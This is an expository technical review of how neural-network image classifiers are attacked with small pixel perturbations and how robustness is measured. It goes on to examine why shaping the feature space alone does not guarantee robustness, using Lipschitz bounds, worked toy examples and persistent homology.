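# Feature-space geometry and the adversarial robustness of neural networks

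## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Such a network can score well on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer despite such alterations. Some researchers try to achieve it by shaping the internal space in which a network represents its inputs before assigning labels. Claims that these methods work need careful checking, because published robustness figures have repeatedly fallen sharply when researchers tried a better attack.

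### The classifier and its feature space

One example is the small network that Durgule (2026) trained in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. Its inputs come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture has 28 by 28 pixels, so an input $x$ is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, turn this list into 3,136 numbers. A final linear layer turns those into ten scores, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

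Everything before the last layer is the feature map, written $\Phi$. The space of its outputs, here with 3,136 dimensions, is the feature space. The scores are then

$$z(x) = W\,\Phi(x) + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per class and $b$ is a list of constants. The score of class $c$ depends on how far $\Phi(x)$ points along row $w_c$, so each class has its own direction in feature space. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use these rows as the feature vectors of the classes. The boundary between two classes $j$ and $k$ is flat in feature space, at right angles to $w_k - w_j$, however crooked it may be among the pictures themselves. The margin is the lead of the correct class $y$ over its nearest rival, $z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i$, and the network errs when the margin turns negative.

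### Perturbations, distances and accuracies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to a correctly classified input $x$ that makes the network misclassify $x+\delta$. Two measures of its size are common. The $\ell_2$ size is ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The two can differ considerably. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.1 but an $\ell_2$ size of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a size of 1 on both measures.

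The adversarial distance of a correctly classified picture is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. Robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a particular attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can be far too high if the attack is weak.

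A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack, distance measure and radius are also given. Typical $\ell_\infty$ radii are 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Some claims can be ruled out from the radius alone. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. No classifier could have achieved that, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. The earlier evaluation had used only a one-step attack.

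### How far a small change moves the features

For a very small perturbation the features move almost linearly: $\Phi(x+\delta) \approx \Phi(x) + J(x)\,\delta$. The matrix $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, whose entries say how fast each feature changes with each pixel. In the clothing network it has 3,136 rows and 784 columns. A toy network with two pixels and two features shows what matters about it. Let its Jacobian be

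$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The perturbation $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ moves the features by $(0.3,\ 0.3)$, three times its length. The perturbation $(0.1,\ -0.1)$ has the same length but moves the features by only $(0.1,\ -0.1)$. Perturbations in other directions are stretched by factors between 1 and 3, so a small circle of perturbations becomes an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of $J$. The larger one is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

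The Jacobian of a real network differs from picture to picture. A Lipschitz constant covers all of them at once: it is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|\Phi(u) - \Phi(v)\|_2 \le K\,\|u-v\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. For a linear map $K$ is simply the spectral norm. For a network, computing $K$ exactly is hard, but a bound is easy. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out the standard one: with activation functions that never stretch distances, such as the common ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), $K$ is at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers.

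That product can be very loose. Suppose the toy map $J$ feeds a second layer with the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, whose spectral norm is also 3. The product bound is 9, but the two matrices multiply to 3 times the identity, so the true constant is 3. The bound is loose here because the second layer stretches most in the direction that the first stretches least. Even a loose bound, combined with a large enough margin, gives a certified radius, a distance within which provably no perturbation changes the prediction.

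### Attacks that follow the gradient

Random noise is a poor way to look for adversarial perturbations because many tiny changes add up only when they all push the output in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear score $w^\top x$. If an attacker moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the score rises by 7.84. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.28.

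Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises, as if it were linear around $x$, and takes one full-size step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the pictures perturbed by this single step, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random noise of the same size. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM pictures.

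Real networks are not linear, so the slope at $x$ can mislead about what lies a full $\varepsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the slope again at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the allowed radius. $\ell_2$ attacks use the gradient divided by its length instead of its sign. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the radius, and careful evaluators repeat it from several. Durgule used 20 steps of size $0.25\varepsilon$ with three starts, and counted the model as failing on a picture if any of the three attacks succeeded.

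Extra steps make the attack stronger. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255, its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean pictures to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

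That has held up less well for other people's networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence approaches certainty. Multiplying every score by a thousand changes no predictions, but it can make the gradient so small that it rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

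Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls;
- the same method aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs the scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. One network's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard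 tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field.

Watching an attack unfold is apparently not a reliable substitute for waiting for its final score. In Durgule's experiments, adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradients. The step at which the prediction first flipped distinguished the networks better, but measuring that is already close to measuring robustness itself.

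### Attacks that need only the label

PGD assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the network's outputs, sometimes just the predicted label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only that label. It starts from random noise that the network already assigns to a wrong class and gradually moves it towards the original picture. Each round makes a random sideways move that keeps its distance from the original constant, then a small move inward, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The algorithm tunes the sideways moves so that about half of them stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

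The attack found perturbations close in size to those of gradient attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median squared change per input value was 5.6 millionths, compared with 5.8 millionths for the best of three gradient attacks. On MNIST its perturbations were larger, at 3.6 thousandths compared with 2.2 thousandths. The attack needs many queries. Later methods such as *ADBA* (2024) need fewer because they compare two candidate directions without first locating the boundary exactly.

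A black-box method that takes less computation builds perturbations on a substitute network and relies on them transferring to the target network. This is a weak test. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under direct PGD kept 86.0% when Mądry and colleagues built the perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy.

### Adversarial training, the usual baseline

The most direct defence is to train on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

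$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is to find the worst perturbation of each training picture, which PGD does approximately. The outer part is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed pictures. With seven PGD steps per picture, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, each weight update needs seven additional gradient computations. The network also has to be large enough. Very small networks trained this way predicted the same class for every picture.

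The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the quality of the inner attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large radii learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. These networks had no robustness against PGD, although such a network can score very well against FGSM. Any other method claimed to improve robustness has to outperform PGD-based adversarial training, or add to the robustness it provides, when both are tested against the same attack.

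### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A network can resist gradient attacks because its gradients are useless to the attacker, even though adversarial perturbations still exist. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three sources of it. Some defences contain steps without a usable derivative. Others add randomness, so one gradient sample is a poor predictor of the next. Others chain so many computations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Of nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference, seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

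They also listed symptoms that should worry an evaluator:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no size limit fails to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial pictures where gradients do not;
- a larger radius does not bring more success.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five checks miss some cases of gradient masking, so passing them all does not prove that a defence is free of it. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites findings that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

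A better test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to circumvent all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. One defence replaced the usual activation function with a rule that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the loss jump, so the gradient at any single point is almost useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the picture. Robust accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also undergone adversarial training, so the added defence had removed protection that adversarial training alone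 would have given.

AI agents can now write some adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that these attacks cannot be automated looks too strong. In the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to read a defence's paper and code and write a working attack. Their best agent had a 21% success rate against defences in their original research code. In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of these defences, and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Those agents ran on 2025 models, so today's agents can probably do at least as well.

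### A ladder of evidence

These tests differ so much in strength that a robustness figure should always come with the rung it stands on.

| Rung | Test | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random changes of a given size | Tolerance of accidents; almost nothing about attackers |
| One-step | FGSM | Little: the loss may be curved, or the gradient masked |
| Many-step | PGD with restarts; AutoAttack at the top of this rung | Real resistance, if the gradients are informative |
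| Adaptive | An attack designed for this defence | The best experimental evidence, until someone finds a better attack |
| Certified | A mathematical proof | A floor that no attack within the radius can break |

The first four rungs give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Occasionally the two bounds nearly meet. Among the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested at a radius of 0.3, the most robust came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered the upper bound to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

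## The argument from feature space to robustness

Researchers who try to make networks robust by shaping their feature space rely on a short argument. They often state it in terms of topology, although most of what they describe is geometry. The difference matters because robustness depends on distances, which topology does not describe.

### Topology and geometry

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive continuous deformation, which is stretching or bending without tearing or gluing. A circle drawn on a rubber sheet can become an ellipse or a long thin loop, but it stays a single closed loop. Geometry studies distances, angles and curvature, which stretching changes. Formally, two spaces have the same topology if there is a homeomorphism between them, which is a continuous one-to-one map from one onto the other whose inverse is also continuous.

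Suppose the features of two classes form two clusters 10 units apart. Shrinking the gap to 0.001 leaves two separate clusters, so the topology is the same, but a tiny nudge can now move a point from one cluster to the other. Robustness is about such nudges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and the radius in its definition of an adversarial example, and describes the classifier's task as keeping its decision boundary away from the data in that norm. The usual norms, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, give the space of pictures the same topology, even though they can give the same perturbation very different sizes.

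Many papers use "topology" for both topological and geometric properties. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) uses it for a feature space in which the classes lie along perpendicular directions, which is a geometric property. Persistent homology combines the two, since it records clusters and loops, which are topological, together with the scales at which they appear, which are geometric.

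### The argument in four steps

Samanta and colleagues give a recent version of the argument. Ordinary training, they say, leaves the features of different classes entangled, so a small perturbation easily pushes a picture into a rival class. If each class had its own subspace, the same perturbation would land in the empty region between classes and the prediction would survive. Stripped of the details of any one method, the reasoning goes like this:

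1. A successful attack must carry the features across a class boundary.
2. The arrangement of the features determines how far away that boundary is.
3. Training can control the arrangement.
4. So training can force attackers to make larger changes to the input.

Step 1 is true by construction. The last layer receives only the features, so the label cannot change unless the features cross a decision boundary. Measurements suggest that they often move much further than that. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the features of attacked and real pictures in the last convolutional layer. Many attacked pictures lay unusually far from their original class, and the great majority lay unusually close to the attacker's target class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues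 that targets the features directly, making small pixel changes until a picture's internal features resemble those of a chosen picture from another class. An image reconstructed from the altered features looked like the chosen picture.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that empty space between clusters protects a network from attack. A linear last layer also assigns every point in the gap between two clusters to some class, so an attacker only has to reach the flat boundary within the gap, not the other cluster.

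Step 2 has an exact form. For a picture of class $c$ and a rival class $k$, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the standard formula for the distance from the features to the boundary between the two classes:

$$d_k(x) = \frac{z_c(x) - z_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|_2}.$$

The margin in feature space is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes. Suppose two classes have weight rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an image of the first class has features $(3,1)$. The first class's score leads by 2 and the rows are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the distance to the boundary is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If training removes the component along the rival's direction, the features become $(3,0)$ and the distance rises to $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$. Class-separation methods are designed to produce this kind of increase.

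The formula depends on the last layer as well as the features, since a badly tilted boundary can pass close to well-separated clusters. In practice, the last layer's weights tend to align with the features. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses a simplified case in which the features of different classes are already as far apart as possible. In this case, gradient descent from a small random start turns each row of the last layer's weights towards the features of its class.

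More importantly, the distance is measured in feature space, while the attacker's changes are measured in pixels, and step 2 gives no way to convert between the two. The two distances can differ greatly in either direction. Small pixel changes can move the features a long way, as Sabour's attack shows, while *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found it easy to construct pairs of pictures that look completely different but have nearly the same features.

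Good evidence supports step 3. Networks trained long after they classify every training picture correctly often show neural collapse. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) describes its three parts: the features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class averages spread as far apart as possible, and the weight rows line up with those averages. Ordinary training therefore arranges the features without any special penalty, and additional penalties can impose more structure. Samanta and colleagues reserve a block of feature coordinates for each class and penalise the squares of all features outside the correct block. *3D-ANC* (2025) pushes class centres towards equal angles in a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes.

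This control weakens on harder tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements of the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them. The ratio is about one ten-thousandth on MNIST but above 1 on the hardest ImageNet subset, where a class is more spread out than the class averages are. The control also applies only to the training images. A penalty computed from $\Phi(x)$ constrains the features of $x$ but does not directly constrain those of $x+\delta$, which are the features that matter to an attacker.

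Steps 1 to 3 are therefore broadly sound, but step 4 does not follow from them. It needs a link between distances in feature space and distances in input space.

### An early attempt to supply the link

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, looked for the link in topology. They compare the classifier with an ideal observer, such as a person, who always labels pictures correctly. The observer also has a feature map, which can be written $\Psi$. For a digit, it might ignore the background pixels. Each feature map gives its own notion of how different two pictures are:

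$$d_\Phi(x,x') = \|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|, \qquad d_\Psi(x,x') = \|\Psi(x)-\Psi(x')\|.$$

Either distance can be zero for two different pictures if the feature map discards whatever distinguishes them. An adversarial example is a picture $x'$ that the observer finds close to $x$ and puts in the same class, but the classifier labels differently. A classifier is "strong-robust" if such pairs $(x, x')$ have probability below some small $\eta$.

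Their main theorem gives a condition for this. Informally, whenever two pictures are close for the observer, they must also be close for the classifier:

$$d_\Psi(x,x') < \delta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; d_\Phi(x,x') < \delta_1.$$

If pictures with nearby features always receive the same label, then no change that is small by the observer's standard can alter the label. Wang and colleagues argue that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and that it holds whenever the two feature spaces are topologically equivalent.

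The intuition is useful, but the theorem has several problems. One is a wording error in its condition, which calls the classifier's topology "finer" than the observer's when, by the paper's own definition, it should be the reverse. For example, a classifier whose features are the same for every picture can never be fooled into changing its answer, and it has the coarsest possible topology.

The continuity assumption is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues assume that for almost every picture there is some distance $\delta_1$ within which the label stays the same. They correctly note that almost all popular classifiers satisfy this, but the distance shrinks to zero as pictures approach the boundary. The proof needs one $\delta_1$ that works for all pictures, which amounts to assuming a fixed margin in feature space. It also needs $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to match. Topology guarantees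 only that sufficiently small changes for the observer are small for the classifier, and those changes may have to be as small as a millionth of a grey level.

The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that two pictures with distant features have different labels. Continuity does not imply this. Two pictures of shoes, for example, can have very different features but the same label.

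The paper's best-known claim is that a single unnecessary feature ruins robustness, however accurate the classifier is. Suppose the classifier's score is $a + \beta b$, where the observer uses feature $a$ and ignores feature $b$, and the label flips when the score drops below zero. For a picture with $a=1$ and $b=0$, the attacker has to lower $b$ by $1/\beta$ to bring the score to zero. That is a change of 0.1 when $\beta = 10$ and a change of 10 when $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta = 0$, changing $b$ doesn't affect the score, although the unnecessary feature is still there. The framework would count even the change of 10 as an attack, because it treats any change in $b$ as invisible. Under a limit on pixel changes, however, the damage depends on how heavily the last layer weights the feature and how easily pixel changes can move it.

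With that correction, the claim describes some real failures well. Wang and colleagues discuss two classifiers of malicious PDF files that used superficial features, such as whether the file had a long comment section. Comments have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious, and researchers in an earlier study had evaded both classifiers every time.

According to one corollary, the choice of norm does not affect robustness if both feature spaces are $\mathbb{R}^n$. Scale is again a problem, because the radius depends on the norm even though all norms on $\mathbb{R}^n$ give the same topology. Two networks can also compute entirely different features even if both feature spaces are $\mathbb{R}^n$.

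Wang and colleagues concluded that a classifier satisfying their continuity condition is robust either almost everywhere or almost nowhere, but their own measurements look more gradual. A residual network on CIFAR-10 scored 94.3% on clean images. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 92.9% when each colour value could change by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, 68.2% at 5 and 29.6% at 10. Random changes of the same sizes had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues explained this difference by arguing that a sphere around a point in feature space corresponds to a very thin ellipsoid in image space, and that the attacker moves along a thin direction. This stretching, which the Jacobian's singular values measure, explains more than the topological theorem does.

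They also tried a remedy they called Siamese training, which penalises the distance between the features of a picture and those of a randomly perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10 it raised the accuracy of another network under FGSM at 10/255 from 20.9% to 66.0%. On MNIST at the same setting, accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 92.8%, while adversarial training reached 95.6%. All these figures come from a one-step attack, so the large CIFAR-10 gain may be partly due to gradient masking. Still, the penalty acts on how far features move when the input moves, which steps 1 to 3 leave out.

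### A bound on the adversarial distance

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) established the link more directly in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, and Yang and colleagues later adapted their derivation to feature maps. The derivation needs only two inequalities.

Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ changes the label of $x$ from $c$ to $k$. Before the attack, the features were at distance $d_k(x)$ from the boundary between the two classes. The attack must have moved them at least that far:

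$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|_2 \;\ge\; d_k(x).$$

Now follow the features as the input moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. At each point, the Jacobian $J$ turns a small input step into a feature step. Adding up the steps gives

$$\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x) = \int_0^1 J(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

No step can be longer than the input step times the spectral norm of $J$. If $M_R$ is the largest spectral norm anywhere within distance $R$ of $x$, and $\delta$ is no longer than $R$, then

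$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|_2 \;\le\; M_R\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Combining the two gives $\|\delta\|_2 \ge d_k(x)/M_R$. Let $d(x)$ be the distance to the nearest boundary. The adversarial distance is then at least $d(x)/M_R$, as long as the attack stays within $R$.

With a feature-space distance of 2 and a largest norm of 10, the attacker must change the input by at least 0.2. Doubling every feature and halving the weights of the last layer leaves the scores unchanged, so every attack works as before. The feature-space distance rises to 4 and the norm to 20, so the bound is still 0.2. A large feature-space distance therefore means little unless we also know the scale of the map that produced it. Yang and colleagues explain that they penalise the Jacobian and not the overall size of the features because a later layer could undo any uniform rescaling. Their regulariser, a training penalty built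 on the bound, limits the largest singular values of the layers up to the feature space.

They write the numerator as $\theta_x\|\Phi(x)\|_2$, where $\theta_x$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and $w_c - w_k$. For a last layer without constants, this is the same distance. A smaller denominator gives a larger bound. One remark in their paper mistakenly links robustness to a larger top eigenvalue of $J^\top J$, which is the square of the spectral norm, but the lemma and the penalty are correct on this point.

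The condition on $R$ is easy to overlook. Suppose $d(x)=2$ and the largest norm is 10, but only within a radius of 0.1. The ratio is again 0.2, yet the map could become much steeper just outside that radius, so the safe distance is only 0.1. Hein and Andriushchenko build this into their result. In the present notation, the guaranteed distance is

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\frac{d(x)}{M_R},\ R\right\}.$$

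Their theorem requires a differentiable classifier, which excludes ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended it to all functions with a Lipschitz constant, including ReLU networks.

The bound is only a lower limit, and the true adversarial distance may be far above it. The two-pixel toy map from before stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by 3 and the direction $(1,-1)$ by 1. Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 2 in feature space, in the direction $(1,-1)$. The map stretches that direction only by 1, so the attacker must change the input by 2. The bound divides 2 by the spectral norm of 3 and guarantees only 0.67. Hein and Andriushchenko's original version uses the gradient of the score difference, so it gives the exact distance of 2 here, and it is exact for every linear classifier. Yang and colleagues accept the looser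 version because they want to train the features before anyone has chosen a last layer.

Replacing the local norm with a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space loosens the bound further. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local estimates of the slope were up to eight times smaller than those from global constants. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) adds that such bounds become much more useful when training controls the Lipschitz constant and accounts for the guarantee.

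### Why the arrangement of clean features is not enough

The bound depends on two quantities, and step 3 of the argument controls only one of them. Step 4 can therefore fail badly, as a one-dimensional example shows. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Input 0 belongs to class A and input 1 to class B, and the last layer predicts B when the single feature exceeds 0.5.

With the map $\Phi(x)=x$, the two clean features are 0 and 1, and the decision boundary in input space is at 0.5. A second map rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first 0.05 of input and then linearly to 1. The clean features are still 0 and 1, so the margin in feature space and any other measure of class separation are the same for both maps. But the boundary in input space is now at 0.05, so an attacker can push input 0 into class B with a change one tenth as large.

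Both maps are homeomorphisms of the interval from 0 to 1, so their topology is identical too. If the ideal observer uses $\Psi(x)=x$, both classifiers' feature spaces are topologically equivalent to the observer's, but only the first classifier resists a change of 0.1. The classifiers differ in robustness only because of scale, which is missing from Wang and colleagues' theorem.

The adversarial distance of input 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.95, while that of input 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The average is still 0.5, so judging a defence by its average adversarial distance can be misleading. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a similar problem with training points at $-1$ and $1$ and uses the smaller of the two distances instead. By that measure, the second map is ten times worse than the first.

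A map that changes direction can make both inputs fragile. For example, the feature could rise from 0 to 0.6 as the input goes from 0 to 0.05, fall slowly to 0.4 at input 0.95, and then rise to 1. The clean inputs keep the same features, but each is now within about 0.042 of a wrong label. The table compares these maps with a fourth, which stays at 0 up to input 0.45, climbs to 1 by 0.55 and stays there.

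| Map | Clean features | Steepest slope | Adversarial distance of input 0 | Adversarial distance of input 1 | Guaranteed distance for input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early rise | 0 and 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Zigzag | 0 and 1 | 12 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Step in the middle | 0 and 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The map with a step in the middle is as steep as the one with an early rise, but it is steep where there are no data. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant around the data, with sharp transitions between classes. For the map with a step in the middle, a global Lipschitz constant of 10 would guarantee robustness only to perturbations of up to 0.05. The local bound guarantees it up to 0.45, because it depends only on the slope near the input, where the map is flat.

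A gentle map always exists when the classes are well separated in input space. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that if the classes are at least $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies every data point correctly under all perturbations smaller than $c/2$. In the example, $c$ is 1, and the straight line, rescaled to run from $-1$ to $1$, is such a function. But training based only on the clean features does not favor it over the zigzag.

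### What happens in trained networks

A real network might avoid such contrived maps, so the example alone does not show that arranging the features is useless in practice. Alqithami (2026) provides some direct evidence in *CÆNL*, which trained image classifiers with a penalty on the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between them. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty and a rule for adjusting its strength raised clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one network and 1.8 on another. Yet classifiers trained with the penalty had almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Alqithami also constructs a four-point example in which a tiny shift flips every prediction while all the clean measurements stay the same.

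The same gap appears in the theory of some defences. Samanta and colleagues derive a "certified" margin from their separated subspaces, but their proof adds the perturbation to the features, not to the picture. Their margin is the $d(x)$ of the bound above. To get a certified radius for pictures, they would have to divide it by a bound on the Jacobian, which the proof does not supply. Another of their results concerns random noise in feature space, so it has little bearing on an attacker who chooses the direction. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proves a lemma that, when all features and class vectors have length 1, a score lead of $\gamma$ survives any feature shift of up to $\gamma/2$. A separate theorem limits how far an input perturbation can shift the features.

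The evidence from adversarially trained networks is more encouraging. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the images with the largest score margins within a single network also have the largest adversarial distances. They examined 32 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and estimated adversarial distances with the FAB attack. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks.

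The other two networks scored 0.28 and 0.43, and both were trained with methods designed to increase the adversarial distance directly. The network that scored 0.43 was one of the more robust CIFAR-10 networks in the group, with a robust accuracy of 63.9%. So a network can be comparatively robust even when its score margins poorly predict which images are safe from attack.

A Lipschitz bound does not explain the high correlations. If scores can change at most 10 times as fast as the input, a picture at distance 0.1 from the boundary can lead by at most 1, and one at distance 0.2 by at most 2. The first might lead by 0.8 and the second by only 0.3, which reverses their order. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest instead that the feature maps of these networks stretch distances by a roughly constant factor, at least in the directions that lead towards the boundary. If the factor is constant, the picture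 further from the boundary in feature space is also further away in pixels, and step 4 becomes reasonable. They found that adversarial distances correlate with how far the features move under the smallest successful attack, which fits this explanation without proving it.

However, all of these networks had been trained on adversarial images, so their training had already affected how features respond to small changes in the input. The correlations show that feature-space distance can be a good guide to adversarial distance once that response is controlled, but not that arranging the features of clean images would control it.

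## Persistent homology and the measured shape of attacked networks

Separating the features of clean inputs does not by itself make a network robust, but the shape of the features can help to detect an attack. Several groups have measured this shape with persistent homology, and attacked inputs often produce a different pattern of clusters and loops from clean ones. There is little evidence so far that changing the shape would prevent an attack.

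### How a barcode works

A Vietoris–Rips complex is built from a set of points and a distance $r$. It has an edge between any two points at most $r$ apart and a filled triangle wherever all three edges are present. Higher-dimensional shapes are filled in by the same rule. As $r$ grows from zero, the complex gains edges and filled shapes.

At the start, every point is its own cluster. When a new line connects two clusters, they merge and one of them ends. Each cluster has a bar in the barcode that starts at zero and stops at the distance where the cluster ends.

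Suppose the points are 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line. At $r=1$ an edge joins 0 to 1 and another joins 5 to 6, so two cluster bars end. At $r=4$ an edge joins 1 to 5, and a third bar ends. All four points are now in one cluster, whose bar never ends. The interval between 1 and 4, when no bars end, reflects the gap between the two pairs.

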